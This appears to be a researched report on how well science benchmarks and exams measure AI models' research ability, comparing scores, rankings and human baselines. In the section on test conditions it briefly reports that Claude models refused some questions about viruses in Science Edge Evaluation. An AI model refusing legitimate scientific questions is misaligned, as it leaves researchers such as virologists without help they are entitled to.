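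Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested whether models detect that evidence is missing. Their benchmark has 1,116 questions about laboratory data in chemistry, biology and materials science. When they removed the images, 28 models reported the missing evidence and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of responses. But the researchers had prompted the models for an answer, so the models may have detected the problem more often than their responses showed.

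### Benchmarks built on scientific data

*Scientists' First Exam* (2025), or SFE, has 830 questions in astronomy, chemistry, earth science, life science and materials science. Experts defined 66 tasks that researchers commonly face and supplied raw data, such as spectra and protein structures. The team then turned the data into images. The simplest tasks involve identifying what is visible, such as counting a certain kind of peak in a spectrum. Others, such as estimating a star's metal content from its spectrum, require specialist knowledge. The rest require comparisons, such as using a composite's X-ray pattern to identify the three materials in it.

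In 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 34.08% on the English version. In the newest comparison, from *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored highest, with 62.97%. That comparison doesn't include the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. Part of the rise may come from looser settings, because the 2025 runs limited every response to 1,024 tokens.

SGI-Bench, introduced in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), covers more of the research process. It divides inquiry into four stages: reviewing what is known, forming an idea, running an experiment and interpreting the results. Models answer questions that require combining information from the literature, propose research plans, complete missing parts of analysis programs and write laboratory procedures. They also interpret sets of scientific images, choosing each answer from at least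 ten options.

The best overall score in December 2025 was 33.83 out of 100, from Gemini 3 Pro. Its code ran without errors 98.85% of the time but passed all five tests on only 36.64% of the problems. GPT-5 ranked first of 24 models at generating ideas but 22nd at planning laboratory work, so an average over the stages hides large differences in a model's performance. GPT-5's ideas scored 76 for novelty and 19 for feasibility.

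By August 2026, GLM-5.2 led eight models on SGI-Bench with 52.41, in the same comparison that gives the SFE scores. The two sets of SGI-Bench results may not be comparable. GLM-5.2 has no score on the comparison's image benchmarks, and the published results don't show how questions with images were counted in its SGI-Bench average.

*Science Edge Evaluation* includes the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 54.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.7%. When Han and colleagues gave eleven models web search, and ten of those a code interpreter too, the best score rose only to 56.1%. Across the eleven models, using tools corrected 708 answers but made 250 correct ones wrong, most often because a model badly combined what it had found with the original evidence.

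Real data don't guarantee construct validity either. Han and colleagues say their benchmark scores whether a conclusion stays within the available evidence, but the judge marks only the final answer. They criticize other benchmarks for the same fault and list it among their own limitations.

Two tests of the same ability should also broadly agree. Intern-S2-Preview-397B, a model specialised for science, came second on SFE with 61.67% but scored 29.0% on *Science Edge Evaluation*, well below the 37.3% average for general-purpose models. Shanghai AI Laboratory made both the model and SFE, so the model's training may suit SFE's questions, although a rival company's model scored higher on SFE. Whatever the reason, at least one of the two scores is a poor guide to how well the model interprets laboratory data in general.

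### Whether the same models lead

The comparison in *Intern-S2-Preview* includes both exam-style and research-based benchmarks, so readers can check whether models rank the same way on both. ResearchClawBench, in the last column, gives AI agents the raw data and related literature for 40 real papers, but not the papers themselves, and scores the research reports the agents write.

| Model | MMLU-Pro (text exams) | MMMU-Pro (picture exams) | SFE | SGI-Bench | ResearchClawBench |
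|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0 | 84.0 | 59.6 | 45.3 | 14.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 76.9 | 59.1 | 49.1 | 21.7 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 89.8 | 80.5 | 61.7 | 49.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 52.1 | 42.8 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 87.8 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 44.4 | 15.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.2 | – | – | 52.4 | 23.4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 87.1 | 77.9 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.9 | – | – | 45.7 | 13.7 |

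The rankings match poorly. The rank correlation between MMMU-Pro and SFE is only 0.2 for the six models with both scores, and the correlation between MMLU-Pro and SGI-Bench is −0.29 for all eight models. Chance could easily produce either figure with so few models, particularly when their MMLU-Pro scores are only four points apart. But some reversals are too large to be chance. For example, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by nearly 5 points on MMMU-Pro and trails it by 7 on SFE.

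Models also rank differently on *LabOPBench* (2026), which has 756 questions about laboratory decisions. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 45.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro came third with 41.9%, although Gemini was the strongest model across ScienceArena's olympiads. With 756 questions, a four-point gap is only slightly larger than chance would explain.

Models also succeed on surprisingly different questions. In *SciOrch*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied the image questions from SGI-Bench, on which no single model got more than 42% right. For 74% of them, at least one of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o was right. If the three models' successes had been unrelated, that figure would be 77%, based on their published scores.

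Guo, Xue and colleagues conclude that the models have complementary strengths. But many of the right answers may have been partly luck, which would also spread them over different questions. Running one model three times would help to distinguish the two explanations. If three runs of Gemini 3 Pro also covered nearly 74% of the questions, luck would be the better explanation.

### Comparing models with people

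A claim that a model is "above the human average" depends on which humans took the test. They may be university applicants, specialists working outside their own field, or graduate students recruited for the study. Only 32.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed had a human baseline.

The olympiads are a demanding comparison because countries send only their best students. In physics, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly above the best human theory score. In chemistry, it scored 48.95 out of 60, well above the gold-medal threshold but below the winner's 57.1. The contestants had five hours for each theory paper and no reference books. They also took a practical exam worth 40% of the total marks in both olympiads, but the models' scores cover only the theory.

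Models also often get an easier version of the exam than students do. In *LiveK12Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.3 on high-school exams when it received the questions as text with separate pictures, but 60.0 when it received only images, which is closer to what a student sees.

We can infer more from a high exam mark about a person than about a model. A student who can solve the prism problem can almost certainly also see which of two lines is longer, notice that a lamp is off and remember what happened in yesterday's lesson. Examiners don't need to test these skills because nearly every candidate has them, but models can lack them.

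*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) tested such skills with 1,505 visual puzzles that need little specialist knowledge. People scored 71.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, scored 47.5%. On puzzles that ask for the differences between two pictures, people scored 77.4% and Gemini 4.8%. The gap is partly due to the test conditions, because the models had to give the exact coordinates of each difference and the testers set Gemini's reasoning effort to low. Newer models may do much better.

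Test conditions can also make exam scores misleadingly low. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.04% on SFE in 2025, by far the lowest of 16 models, because it used up its 1,024 tokens on reasoning and often didn't reach an answer. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Claude models refused some questions about viruses, and the judge counted each refusal as wrong. These refusals would matter to a virologist choosing an assistant, but they don't show that the models lack the knowledge.

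### The case for exams

Exams tend to cover a subject more fully than research-based benchmarks, and their answers are usually easier to check. A few years of exam papers cover a whole syllabus, while ResearchClawBench averages four tasks per field. In LabOPBench, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the eight models tested, marked the answers. Experts wrote the marking criteria, but the two models could still favour their own style of answer.

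Known human results are also valuable, even though comparing them with model scores has problems. Readers understand what passing an entrance exam means, but a score of 23.4 on ResearchClawBench is hard to interpret without a score from human researchers on the same tasks.

Exams can also be good measures of narrower abilities. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, to be a generally valid test of school maths, even though contamination has probably raised its scores. They have reservations about treating the results as a measure of general logical reasoning. The same distinction applies to MMSciBench, which is reasonable evidence of how well models answer hard high-school maths and physics questions with definite answers.

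### Whether exam scores predict research

ResearchClawBench offers a rough test of whether exams predict research performance. Across the eight models in the table, its rank correlation with the MMLU-Pro exam is 0.26. Six of the models are in the same order on both, but Gemini 3.1 Pro does much worse on the research tasks than its exam score suggests, and GLM-5.2 does much better. The exam therefore seems to predict research performance to some extent, but choosing the model with the highest exam score would have meant choosing the second-worst of the eight for the research tasks.

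Tests of AI agents were better predictors of ResearchClawBench scores. In the same report, five general agent benchmarks have correlations with ResearchClawBench ranging from 0.48 to 0.81. The highest is for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software-engineering problems. This makes sense, because an agent that turns raw data into a report has to write programs, notice when they fail and keep going for a long time. An exam question tests very little of that. Eight models are too few to establish which tests predict better, and ResearchClawBench's tasks reward an agent for reproducing known findings, so even a high score doesn't prove that it could make new ones.

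Discoveries are more direct evidence than exam scores that a system can do scientific work. *SciOrch* cites systems that pair language models with automated search to find new algorithms and mathematical constructions, and systems whose hypotheses researchers have tested in the laboratory. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, is an early example of the first kind. It was applied to the cap set problem, the problem of finding the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

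Google's AI co-scientist, from 2025, is an example of the second kind. It proposed existing drugs as possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose which suggestions to pursue, and some of the drugs inhibited cancer cells in laboratory tests, an early step towards a treatment. Models have since produced much larger results in mathematics, where others can check a proof without repeating an experiment.

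Exam scores would have predicted FunSearch's success poorly. Its language model was weak by the standards of 2026, but it could suggest an enormous number of short programs, and an automatic checker kept the ones that worked. FunSearch needed only one very good suggestion, but all the bad ones would have lowered the model's score on an exam. A chemist who needs a week to test each suggestion can't test nearly as many, so the share that are right matters far more.
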